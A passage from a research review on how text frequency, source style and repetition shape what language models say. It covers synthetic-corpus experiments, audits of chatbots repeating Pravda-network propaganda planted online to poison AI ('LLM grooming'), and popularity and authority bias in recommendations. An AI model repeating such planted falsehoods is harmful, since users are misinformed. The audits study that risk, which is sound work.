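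A frequency-matching model would prefer the false answer in every pair, because it would always give that answer a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4. The observed 72% is below that 100% baseline, so it doesn't show that the model exaggerated the 60% majority in the corpus. It is also only weak evidence that the model resisted the falsehood. The probabilities of such a small model vary from problem to problem, and a modest majority may not be enough to decide every pair, so the results fit a model that follows the majority imperfectly.

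Scattered errors had a different effect. Krestnikov trained an 86-million-parameter model on one, two or four wrong solutions for every right one, with two runs at each ratio.

| Wrong solutions per right one | Baseline | Correct share | Correct share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The share of correct answers fell as errors became more common in the training text, but it stayed above the baseline. The first figure is lower than the earlier 59.0% because this test included some problems whose possible answers overlapped with those of others.

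The last row also shows that the right answer can be the most likely one even when 80% of the solutions in the corpus are wrong. If the four errors all differ, they share the 64% that doesn't go to the right answer, which is at most 16% each on average, so the right answer would usually be the most likely. Software that always picks the most likely answer could therefore be right most of the time, while sampling would give a wrong answer in most conversations.

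For claim (b), that a common falsehood beats a rarer truth, this means that the total number of false statements is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Twenty pages that each give a different wrong date for a battle may mislead a model less than five that all give the same wrong date. A popular misconception, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, is closer to the consistent false rule, because people who get it wrong tend to give the same answer.

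The same difference appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. Krestnikov doesn't treat this as evidence of a preference for truth, because splitting probability among different wrong answers can make the right answer the most likely one here too.

### Withdrawn claims and remaining limits

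Krestnikov began with a theory based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space, and unrelated errors take more space to store than errors that follow a rule. This suggested that models should reject a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe. Krestnikov claimed to have found this in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after measuring the correct share.

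One experiment replaced the single false rule in the corpus with two, chosen at random. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, which the first version presented as support for the theory. But the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent preference for correct answers came from splitting the errors between the false rules. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% while the correct share fell to 38.7%.

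A second experiment used a single false rule that required a table of 1 to 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, longer tables raised the correct share from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov counted only the error in the corpus. When Krestnikov counted every error the rule could produce, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% as the tables grew. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size prefer the truth and that consistent errors fall below chance for a reason other than length. Compression may still explain the difference between scattered and consistent errors, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

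The use of mathematics is a serious limit. A model that learns the correct rule can work out the right answer to a new problem, but no rule lets it predict scattered errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays and capital cities don't follow such a rule either, so the truth may have less of an advantage there. The Wikipedia experiment could have tested this with random substitutions, but there were so many possible errors that the result couldn't be interpreted.

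Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and all the results come from one author. Krestnikov published the code and the results of individual runs, so others can repeat the work. The most useful extension would use a corpus of arbitrary facts with a short, known list of wrong answers for each.

### Learning which writers are reliable

Krestnikov kept the style of right and wrong solutions the same. In ordinary text, a model can often use the style or source of a passage to predict whether it will be accurate. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group writers who tend to be truthful into a "persona" and learn the features those writers share.

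Researchers trained small models on equations that each began with a label for the writer. Every operator had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, two writers were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong about all four. Other writers used only three of the operators. When one of these writers had been right about all three, the model tended to give the right answer for the fourth, which it had never seen that writer use. It also extended an unreliable writer's errors to the fourth operator.

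In a second corpus, the three main writers were each right about only two operators, so no group was generally truthful. The model now tended to give the wrong answer for the same reliable writer, because the most similar main writer was wrong about the fourth operator. Seeing right answers for every operator was not enough without a pattern connecting the writers who gave them.

This offers a way for a model to produce a rare truth instead of a common falsehood, but the model could still be matching frequencies within a group of similar writers instead of across the whole corpus, for example by treating textbooks separately from forum posts. Joshi and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in ordinary text by labelling every writer. A model trained on web pages has to infer from the writing which writers are reliable.

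Their evidence from a larger model is mixed. They trained Alpaca, an early open assistant, on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, then tested it on the other 164. The share of its answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automated judge and from 32% to 58% with human judges. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

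However, TruthfulQA questions often contain a false assumption, so the right answer is often "no." Alpaca may have learned this pattern rather than to tell the truth in general. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, training it to answer truthfully raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Training it to give false answers had a clearer effect, reducing that share to 31%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models generalize from training on false answers than from training on true ones.

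### The look of reliability

A model that uses style as a clue may favor a false statement because its style looks reliable. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this by inventing 1,000 people and writing conflicting biographies of each. A newspaper-style text might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while one written like a novel said that she was born in Paris in 1803. Each version appeared equally often. The researchers further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these texts, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability. Because each fact had only two versions, favoring one style 50% of the time would mean no preference.

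The model favoured newspaper style over novels in 63.9% of comparisons and over social media in 60.7%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. The preferences varied a lot by type of fact: the model favoured newspapers over novels 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% of the time for employers. Three other models of about the same size also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57% to 77%, and in the Pythia family the preference grew with model size.

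None of the biographies was true, so these scores measure a preference for text that looks reliable. That preference would improve accuracy where formal writing is more accurate, but it would also make a model more likely to repeat a false claim that appeared in a newspaper.

Li and colleagues then examined where the preference might come from. They added neutral biographies of some of the people, each agreeing with either the newspaper or the novel, and tested the model on other people who had no such biography. When the biographies agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten agreed with the novels, the model came to favour novels.

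The model had learned which style usually agreed with the majority and applied this pattern to facts about new people. Frequency can therefore affect an answer even when both versions of the fact are equally common. A source gains influence by agreeing with other text on other subjects, whether or not that text is correct. The experiment changed the later training of an existing model, and the researchers couldn't afford to test whether pretraining creates the original preference in the same way.

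### Internal signals of truth

A model might also recognize unreliable passages without stylistic cues. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* explores this with the artificial corpus in which true statements appear next to other true statements, and calculates how much a model gains from working out whether a passage is true. If half the passages are true, this saves one bit when predicting the second statement. If 99% are true, the average saving is only about 0.08 bits, so there is much less incentive to learn the distinction.

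Small models still learned to distinguish true passages from false ones when 99% were true, but slowly. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a simple formula could separate true from false passages using the models' internal activity only after about 7,500 steps. Once this happened, the models became less confident in the usual answer when a false statement came before it.

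The researchers looked for a similar pattern in a collection of news articles that marks whether each event is certain to have happened. About 2.1% of events were labeled certainly false. Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.09% had this label on both events, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But an event also gets this label when an article accurately reports that it didn't happen, such as a strike that did not take place. The result shows that events that didn't happen tend to appear together, which is only indirect evidence that false claims do.

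The researchers tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters more directly. When they put two false statements before a factual sentence, the model was about 4.6 times less likely to produce the right ending than after true statements. They then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separated true from false statements, and the right ending became more likely again. A model of this size can therefore use the accuracy of nearby text, although the researchers doubt that it uses the same mechanism as their small models.

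None of this separates truth from frequency, because the "true" answer in the artificial corpus is the one that appears most often with its subject. If the most common answer were a myth, the same training would lead the model to represent the myth as true. A fairer test would use facts whose correct answers appear less often than the wrong ones, and check whether the internal signal follows the correct answer or the more common one.

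### Estimating causes without training again

Training several models on altered text is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used existing models to try to estimate the effect of word counts. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a missing word in a sentence instead of continuing it. They tested whether such a model chooses the name that appears most often with the subject, regardless of which fact the sentence is about.

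For the web browser Safari, for instance, Apple appeared in 269 sentences and Google in 256. The researchers compared how often a model's answer matched the most common name with how often it matched the second most common. They used sentences such as "Safari is a product of…" and others that changed the meaning, such as "Safari was sold to…". They also grouped the counts into five ranges to account for their size.

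In BERT-base, being the most common name raised the chance of a match by an estimated 18.5 percentage points. The effect was 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves. It was close to zero in models with random parameters, which shows that it depended on training. The effect also varied by subject. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but only 2 for places of birth.

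Elazar and colleagues take the first figure to mean that BERT-base relies on these counts for 18.5% of its predictions. That goes too far, because a difference between two groups of answers can't show what any particular answer depended on. Treating the difference as a causal effect also assumes that the researchers measured everything that influences both the counts and the answers, which they acknowledge they can't test.

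Some of their altered sentences allow another explanation. If a model completes "Paris is not the capital of…" with "France", the method counts this as following co-occurrence, but the model may have recalled the true fact and ignored the word "not". Deleting documents and retraining, as Kandpal and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence because it changes the counts directly. The BERT results also don't show how large the effect is in current assistants, which have a different design and far more training.

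### Contradictions in the prompts of larger models

Researchers can test much larger models with less computation by putting contradictory text in the prompt instead of training on it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables with conflicting facts about an invented subject, such as a person or building, and attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. This extends to larger models the finding that models favour text that looks reliable, though here the prompt named the source instead of leaving the model to infer it from style.

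Repetition could overturn these preferences. When the researchers showed the same table from the same social media user twice, all 13 models favoured it over a single table from a government source. The second copy shifted the probabilities by 30 percentage points on average, although it added no evidence. Two tables from different users shifted them only slightly more, by 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was 6 points, and the models still favoured the government source. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people supporting a claim.

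Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues combined a similar instruction with training for one 4-billion-parameter model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they repeated a table. The combination reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% while keeping most of the model's original preference between sources.

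*The SMeL Test* (2025) also placed conflicting sources in the prompt and found that none of the models consistently followed the reliable one. Order also affected some models, with Llama models tending to favour the first source and GPT-4o often favouring the last. A test of repetition should therefore vary the order of the passages, as Schuster and colleagues did.

These experiments are relevant to assistants that search the web, because a search may return several copies of the same article. They are weaker evidence about training. A model can compare passages directly when they are all in its prompt, but during pretraining the passages may appear far apart, and each makes a small change to the model's parameters. Two copies in a prompt could easily change a model's answer even if two copies among trillions of tokens of training text had little effect.

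## Checking chatbots against false claims repeated on purpose

A web search may return many copies of one false story because someone has deliberately spread it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages but have few readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the sites were probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

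The nonprofit estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, a figure NewsGuard gives for 2024. NewsGuard found 207 false claims on the sites. If every article had made one of them, each claim would have appeared about 17,000 times that year on average. The real number is unknown because much of what the sites copy may be ordinary state news.

The copies of a claim all contain the same error, so they resemble the consistent false rule that Krestnikov's small models learned as readily as the true one. The network is therefore a real-world test of claim (b), that models favor a common falsehood over a rarer truth.

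### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and published the results in March 2025. Its analysts wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 34% of their 450 responses, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%. Six of the ten treated the ban as fact when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

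Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

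| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts per chatbot | 45, on 15 claims | 13, each asked 8 times |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to the network than in how often they repeated its claims.

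### Why the rates differ

Different scoring rules explain part of the gap. NewsGuard's count of misinformation included responses that repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the claim. In their data, 20 responses linked to the network and either described conflicting reports or called the claim unverified. Adding all of these to the 21 failures would raise the rate from 5% to 10%. Also leaving out the three questions on well-debunked claims would raise it to at most 13%, still far below 34%.

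Wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. A chatbot can answer that correctly with one word, but it has to reject the premise of NewsGuard's "why" question to answer correctly. The choice of chatbots may also matter. Pi and Perplexity performed worst in a later NewsGuard audit, which beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises, and Alyukov and colleagues tested neither. Timing could have helped too. NewsGuard's report had been online for nearly seven weeks when Alyukov and colleagues asked its five questions, so a search could find a page explaining that those claims were false.

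Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and didn't publish all of them. The first objection applies mainly to the third of the prompts that were malicious. Four of the ten chatbots also repeated a false claim in response to the neutral question "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules class such answers as debunks.

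NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by saying that some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. It also argues that later replications get different results because developers update their models and new debunks appear. The fact that people use chatbots in these ways is a good reason to include such prompts, but it doesn't make the 34% an estimate of what an ordinary user would encounter. To estimate that, NewsGuard would have to weight each type of prompt by how often people use it.

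### Links, false answers and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics with so little reliable text that unreliable text dominates. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda. Two of their questions come close to a controlled comparison. When they asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that major outlets have often debunked, no chatbot linked to the network. When they changed "Ukraine" to "Armenia", Copilot linked to it all eight times.

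The overall pattern is weaker evidence than one might expect from 416 responses, because all 34 links came from five questions and Copilot produced 28 of them. None of the five was among the three well-debunked questions, but that would happen by chance about one time in five even if the type of question made no difference. The paper's statistical test gives a stronger result because it treats repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence.

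Only four of the 21 responses that supported a false claim linked to the network. Gemini gave about 14 of those responses and never linked to it. The answers without such links could have come from other websites, from training or from guessing, so the audit's evidence for data voids is mostly about which sources chatbots cite.

Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce links across all types of question, and took the narrow pattern as evidence against it. But flooding the web with false claims should also work best on topics with little other coverage. Sadeghi (2025) makes this argument for NewsGuard in *AI and Data Voids*. After a Russian strike in January 2025, state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor, yet several chatbots repeated the story. There was little reliable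 text about Hansen because the propagandists had invented him. A data void can therefore be part of a campaign's method as well as an alternative explanation for its success.

### Separating training from retrieval

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because its model learned it in training or because the chatbot retrieved it from the web while answering. NewsGuard's report describes both routes, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented NewsGuard's audit as a finding about training data. The audit can't support that conclusion because NewsGuard reported no comparison of the same chatbots with and without search. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues can't support it either, because they let each chatbot decide whether to search. For the same reason, the low rate they found doesn't rule out an effect of training.

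The most direct check is to ask the same model the same question with search on and with search off. If the false answer appears only with search on, retrieval is the likely cause. If it appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, or it may be accepting the question's premise. A control question can help separate these two explanations, such as why Zelensky banned an app that no article has claimed he banned. If the model explains that ban too, its answer about Truth Social is poor evidence that it was trained on propaganda.

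Testers should also check whether the pages a chatbot cites actually make the claim. A chatbot that gives no links may still have used a web page. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or retrieved it while answering. A model can't have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting text. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot supported the Azov story with an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out. That is too little time for a developer to collect the article, train a model on it and release the model, so the chatbot must have retrieved it. Dates are less useful for older claims,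 such as the one about laboratories in Ukraine, because the chatbot could have either learned them in training or retrieved them.

A before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's monthly audit doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year chatbots gained web access, but they also began answering prompts they would previously have declined. Answering more prompts could raise the rate of false claims even if web search had no effect.

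The number of articles the Pravda network publishes doesn't show how many end up in training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the network's domains and believed they were the first to do so. The network's claims could still get in through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training.

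*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies as evidence that government control of the media already affects models through training. In one comparison, models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. These results make it plausible that the Pravda network also affects models, but state media are long-established publishers with a large output, and giving favourable answers is different from repeating a specific false claim.

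### Tests of newer chatbots

In June 2026, Sadeghi (2026) repeated the one-in-three figure in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* without running a new test. Sadeghi co-wrote the NewsGuard audit and now works for Alethea, a company that sells tools for detecting such campaigns. Sadeghi cites three independent investigations of the network as a reason to trust the finding. All three documented the network, but only NewsGuard's tested chatbots.

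Newer chatbots seem to do better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots with web access in July 2026. They used 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and asked one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters on average, compared with 48% in the March 2025 audit. Some of that rise may be because the new test had no malicious prompts. However, an answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

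A study by the British think tank Demos was less favourable, but its models were older. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers tested five models on 50 claims from a fake Russian human rights group. About 17% of responses endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 31% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The responses in that 31% didn't necessarily repeat anything false. OpenAI objected that it had since retired its model in the study, which it had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

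Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims it was investigating, both before and after it published its articles about them. This comes close to testing what happens when someone fills a data void. Full Fact lists far fewer mistakes from after publication than from before, but some persisted. Grok, for example, still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Full Fact did not include a control group of claims it left unchecked, so other new articles or changes to the chatbots could explain part of the improvement.

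Many of Full Fact's examples also involve identifying images and videos, which is a different task from resisting a repeated statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, though the false claim in circulation was a wrong caption. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, an error that could come from training text written before he took office.

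### Volume of false text or lack of reliable text

The available evidence suggests that a lack of reliable text predicts chatbot failures better than heavy repetition of a false claim does. Russia has repeatedly denied responsibility for the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, but news outlets around the world have covered it thoroughly. According to Sadeghi, when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre, all except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity, despite Russia's denials.

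The largest audit also found low failure rates outside narrow topics. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. With so many questions, a few unusual ones can't determine the result as they could in an audit of 13 or 15 claims.

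GDI, by contrast, chose only questions about data voids, such as whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers attributed the claim to Russia or added a warning. Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. These rates are much higher than Greene and Shapiro's, as the data-void explanation predicts, but the two studies used different models and scoring, and GDI didn't include well-covered claims for comparison.

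Blocking propaganda sites may not help much if nothing reliable replaces them. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, which is not a meaningful difference. Sadeghi similarly reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian claims from other sites. Sadeghi blames the "saturation" of the web with each story, though a lack of rebuttals would have the same effect.

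Volume may still matter within a data void. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which combines the two explanations. None of these audits counted the false and reliable pages available for each claim. To separate the explanations, testers could count these pages before questioning the chatbots, then compare claims that have equally few reliable pages but very different numbers of false ones. If chatbots failed equally often on claims with 10 false pages and claims with 10,000, the extra repetition would have made no difference.

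## Testing whether models name the best known instead of the best

Claim (c) is that models show popularity bias, a tendency to choose well-known items over less-known ones of equal or better quality. It is harder to test than claims about facts, such as whether Zelensky banned Truth Social, because there is no correct answer to which hotel is best or which paper a newcomer should read first.

Counting how often a model recommends famous papers isn't enough to show that it favors fame over quality, because fame partly reflects quality. Suppose a field has 100 well-known papers, half of them excellent, and 900 obscure ones, a tenth of them excellent. A model that picked at random from the excellent papers would choose a well-known one 36% of the time, although well-known papers make up only 10% of the field. Comparing those two percentages would wrongly suggest that the model was biased toward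 well-known papers.

### Separating fame from merit

One approach is to compare a model's choices with expert judgements. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) describes a test in which models must find 4,994 biomedical articles that at least three experts had recommended. The pool also contains 4,538 articles that no expert had recommended, taken from the same issues of the same journals, so a journal's reputation is little help in telling them apart. However, experts who can see the authors' names may favour famous authors themselves, and they may never have read some of the articles they didn't recommend. Blind judgements would be a better standard. Measured against them, a model with popularity bias should wrongly pick famous articles more often than obscure ones.

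Testers can also offer the model candidates that differ only in fame, such as two hotels with the same price, location and guest ratings, one of which belongs to a famous chain. Real candidates rarely match this closely, and any difference the tester missed could explain the model's choice.

Swapping authors' names avoids this problem. If a model recommends a paper under one set of names but not another, the paper's content can't explain the difference. Hiding the names is simpler, but a model may still recognize a famous paper from its title.

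### Citations compared with human choices

Most research on popularity bias in scholarship compares models' suggestions with the references that human authors chose, which is a weaker standard. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. The median citation count of its suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, and results were similar for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

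These counts cover only the 64% of suggestions that matched a real paper, since an invented paper has no citations. GPT-4 also tended to invent references where the human authors had cited less popular work. The gap may therefore reflect which papers the model could recall, as in claim (a), more than which it preferred, because a model that has memorized only famous papers can't recommend an obscure one.

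A larger study by the same group, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real work. Of these, over 60% were among the most cited 1% for their field and year, more than twice the human rate. GPT-4o's real references for a paper were still more cited when the researchers compared them with the same number of the most cited works in the human list. This rules out the explanation that the model simply recalled the most famous part of an ordinary reference list, but it may still have favored famous works because it recalled others poorly.

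Newer models show the same tendency, but its strength depends on the purpose of the citation. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 language-processing papers, removed single sentences that contained citations, and had six models write replacements. The models saw the sentences before and after the missing one and had to cite the same number of works. The works GPT-5.1 chose were about 3.6 times as highly cited as those people chose for the same purpose, and DeepSeek-V3.2's were about 4.5 times as highly cited. The difference was largest when the sentence cited a work to support a claim. It was much smaller when the purpose was to disagree with the cited work or improve on it, and in those cases two models chose less cited works than people did.

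Some of this gap may come from timing. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so their authors could cite recent work that the models had never seen and that had not had time to collect many citations. Recall may be a factor here too, since only 40% to 82% of suggestions matched a real publication, depending on the model.

The result can reverse depending on which papers the models' recommendations are compared with. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) found that older models recommended works with fewer citations than the "actual key literature" of a field. But key literature is usually highly cited, so the recommended works can have fewer citations than key literature and still have more than the works in a typical reference list.

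### Asking who the leading people are

Some studies find that models name famous people, but because their prompts ask for fame, the answers can't show whether models name the best-known people instead of the best. For example, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) used a prompt that requested 50 scholars, each "with one of their most famous essays".

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models to name physicists, using several kinds of request, three times a day for a month. The models favoured senior, productive and highly cited scholars. When asked for the five most influential experts, they often named people above the 78th percentile of authors in a database of American Physical Society journals. This is weak evidence of bias, because the database has more than 80,000 authors and the true top five should be above the 99.99th percentile on any sensible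 measure of influence.

The requests for early-career researchers are more revealing, because checking career length doesn't require deciding who is best. Five of the six models were less accurate on these requests than on requests for senior scholars. The sixth gave no usable answers about senior scholars, so its accuracy can't be compared. Old text may explain some of the errors, since a physicist described as promising in 2005 is no longer early in their career. The models didn't always name famous people. When asked for physicists similar to a randomly chosen woman in the database, they tended to name people near the 50th percentile, with an average career of 10.5 years.

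Language models can favor the same few names even when asked in different languages. Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" in ten languages. They covered 15 professions, with five adjectives for each, and asked every question five times, for 11,250 answers in total. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. Isaac Newton was the most common mathematician in every language. Answers about political figures varied more. Gandhi was the most common name in six languages, and Mao Zedong was the most common in Russian and Chinese.

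Answers contained 5.8 names on average, and the 96.4% figure counts every answer that mentioned Turing, whether or not it ranked him first. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and most computer scientists might well include Turing in a list of six. The software that extracted names from the translated answers may also have missed non-Western names more often than Western ones, which would make the answers look more alike than they were.

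The adjectives included both "greatest" and "most famous", which allows a more direct test of claim (c). The researchers found only slight differences between adjectives in how many names the models gave and how unusual those names were, but they didn't analyse the order of the names. Comparing the first name given for "greatest" with the first given for "most famous" would show how often a model doesn't distinguish between the two, though in some professions the same person may deserve both titles.

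### The same paper with a different reputation

Models rely much less on recall when the prompt lists the candidates. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 computer-science queries, each with ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count and authors, with their institutions and h-indices (a measure of how much others cite their work). The researchers then repeated each query after swapping the marks of prestige between high-ranking and low-ranking papers. In a third version, they gave some middle-ranking papers inflated figures and elite venues. The titles and abstracts stayed the same in all three versions.

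The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations. It changed 63.2% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates somewhat overstate the effect of prestige. The models ran with their default settings, which usually involve random sampling, so some recommendations would change even if the prompt stayed the same. Running the original version twice and subtracting the share of recommendations that changed between runs would give a fairer estimate.

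The table shows which papers the models chose, grouped by their real standing and averaged over all eight models.

| | Top papers | Middle papers | Low papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Chosen with real details | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Chosen after the swap | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Chosen after inflating some middle papers | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

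Taking prestige away from the top papers removed almost all their advantage over chance. Random noise is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because their share fell only to 49.1% in the third version, where they kept their own details. The evidence that adding prestige helps other papers is much weaker. Low-ranking papers that gained prestige did no better than chance, and inflating the details of middle-ranking papers raised that group's share by only two percentage points. The paper concludes that models follow authority, but only 40.9% of the recommendations that changed after the swap moved to a paper with more prestige.

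It is also debatable whether all of this counts as bias. Someone who has read only an abstract could reasonably take publication at a selective conference as a sign of sound work. Jinadu and colleagues reply that the prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the query, not the most prestigious one. The results under their strictest instruction, which was to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, are a better answer to the objection. Changes fell from 44.2% under the neutral instruction to 31.4% under the strictest. Some of the remaining changes may be noise, but any that aren't are hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

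A milder instruction not to consider fame had the opposite effect on the three leading models, raising their combined rate of changed recommendations by 3.9 percentage points. Under the strictest instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell by three-quarters, from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the rate of changed recommendations fell by less than a third. An audit based only on models' explanations would therefore overestimate how well such an instruction works.

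### Swapping the authors' names

Invented names let researchers study other features of authors without fame affecting the results. For *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2025) collected 660 articles from 22 fields and gave four models lists of works that each article had cited. The study replaced all the authors' names with invented ones, and each work appeared sometimes with men's names and sometimes with women's. The models had to choose the most relevant works, usually ten out of 20 to 48.

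The study measures bias as

(m − f) / (m + f),

where m is how often the models chose a work when it had men's names and f is how often they chose it when it had women's names. Zero means no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.031 when most of the list had male authors and 0.020 when most had female authors. In other words, it chose men's work about 6% more often in the first case and 4% more often in the second. Claude Sonnet instead favoured whichever gender was more common in the list, by about 4% either way. A short instruction to ignore gender made little difference.

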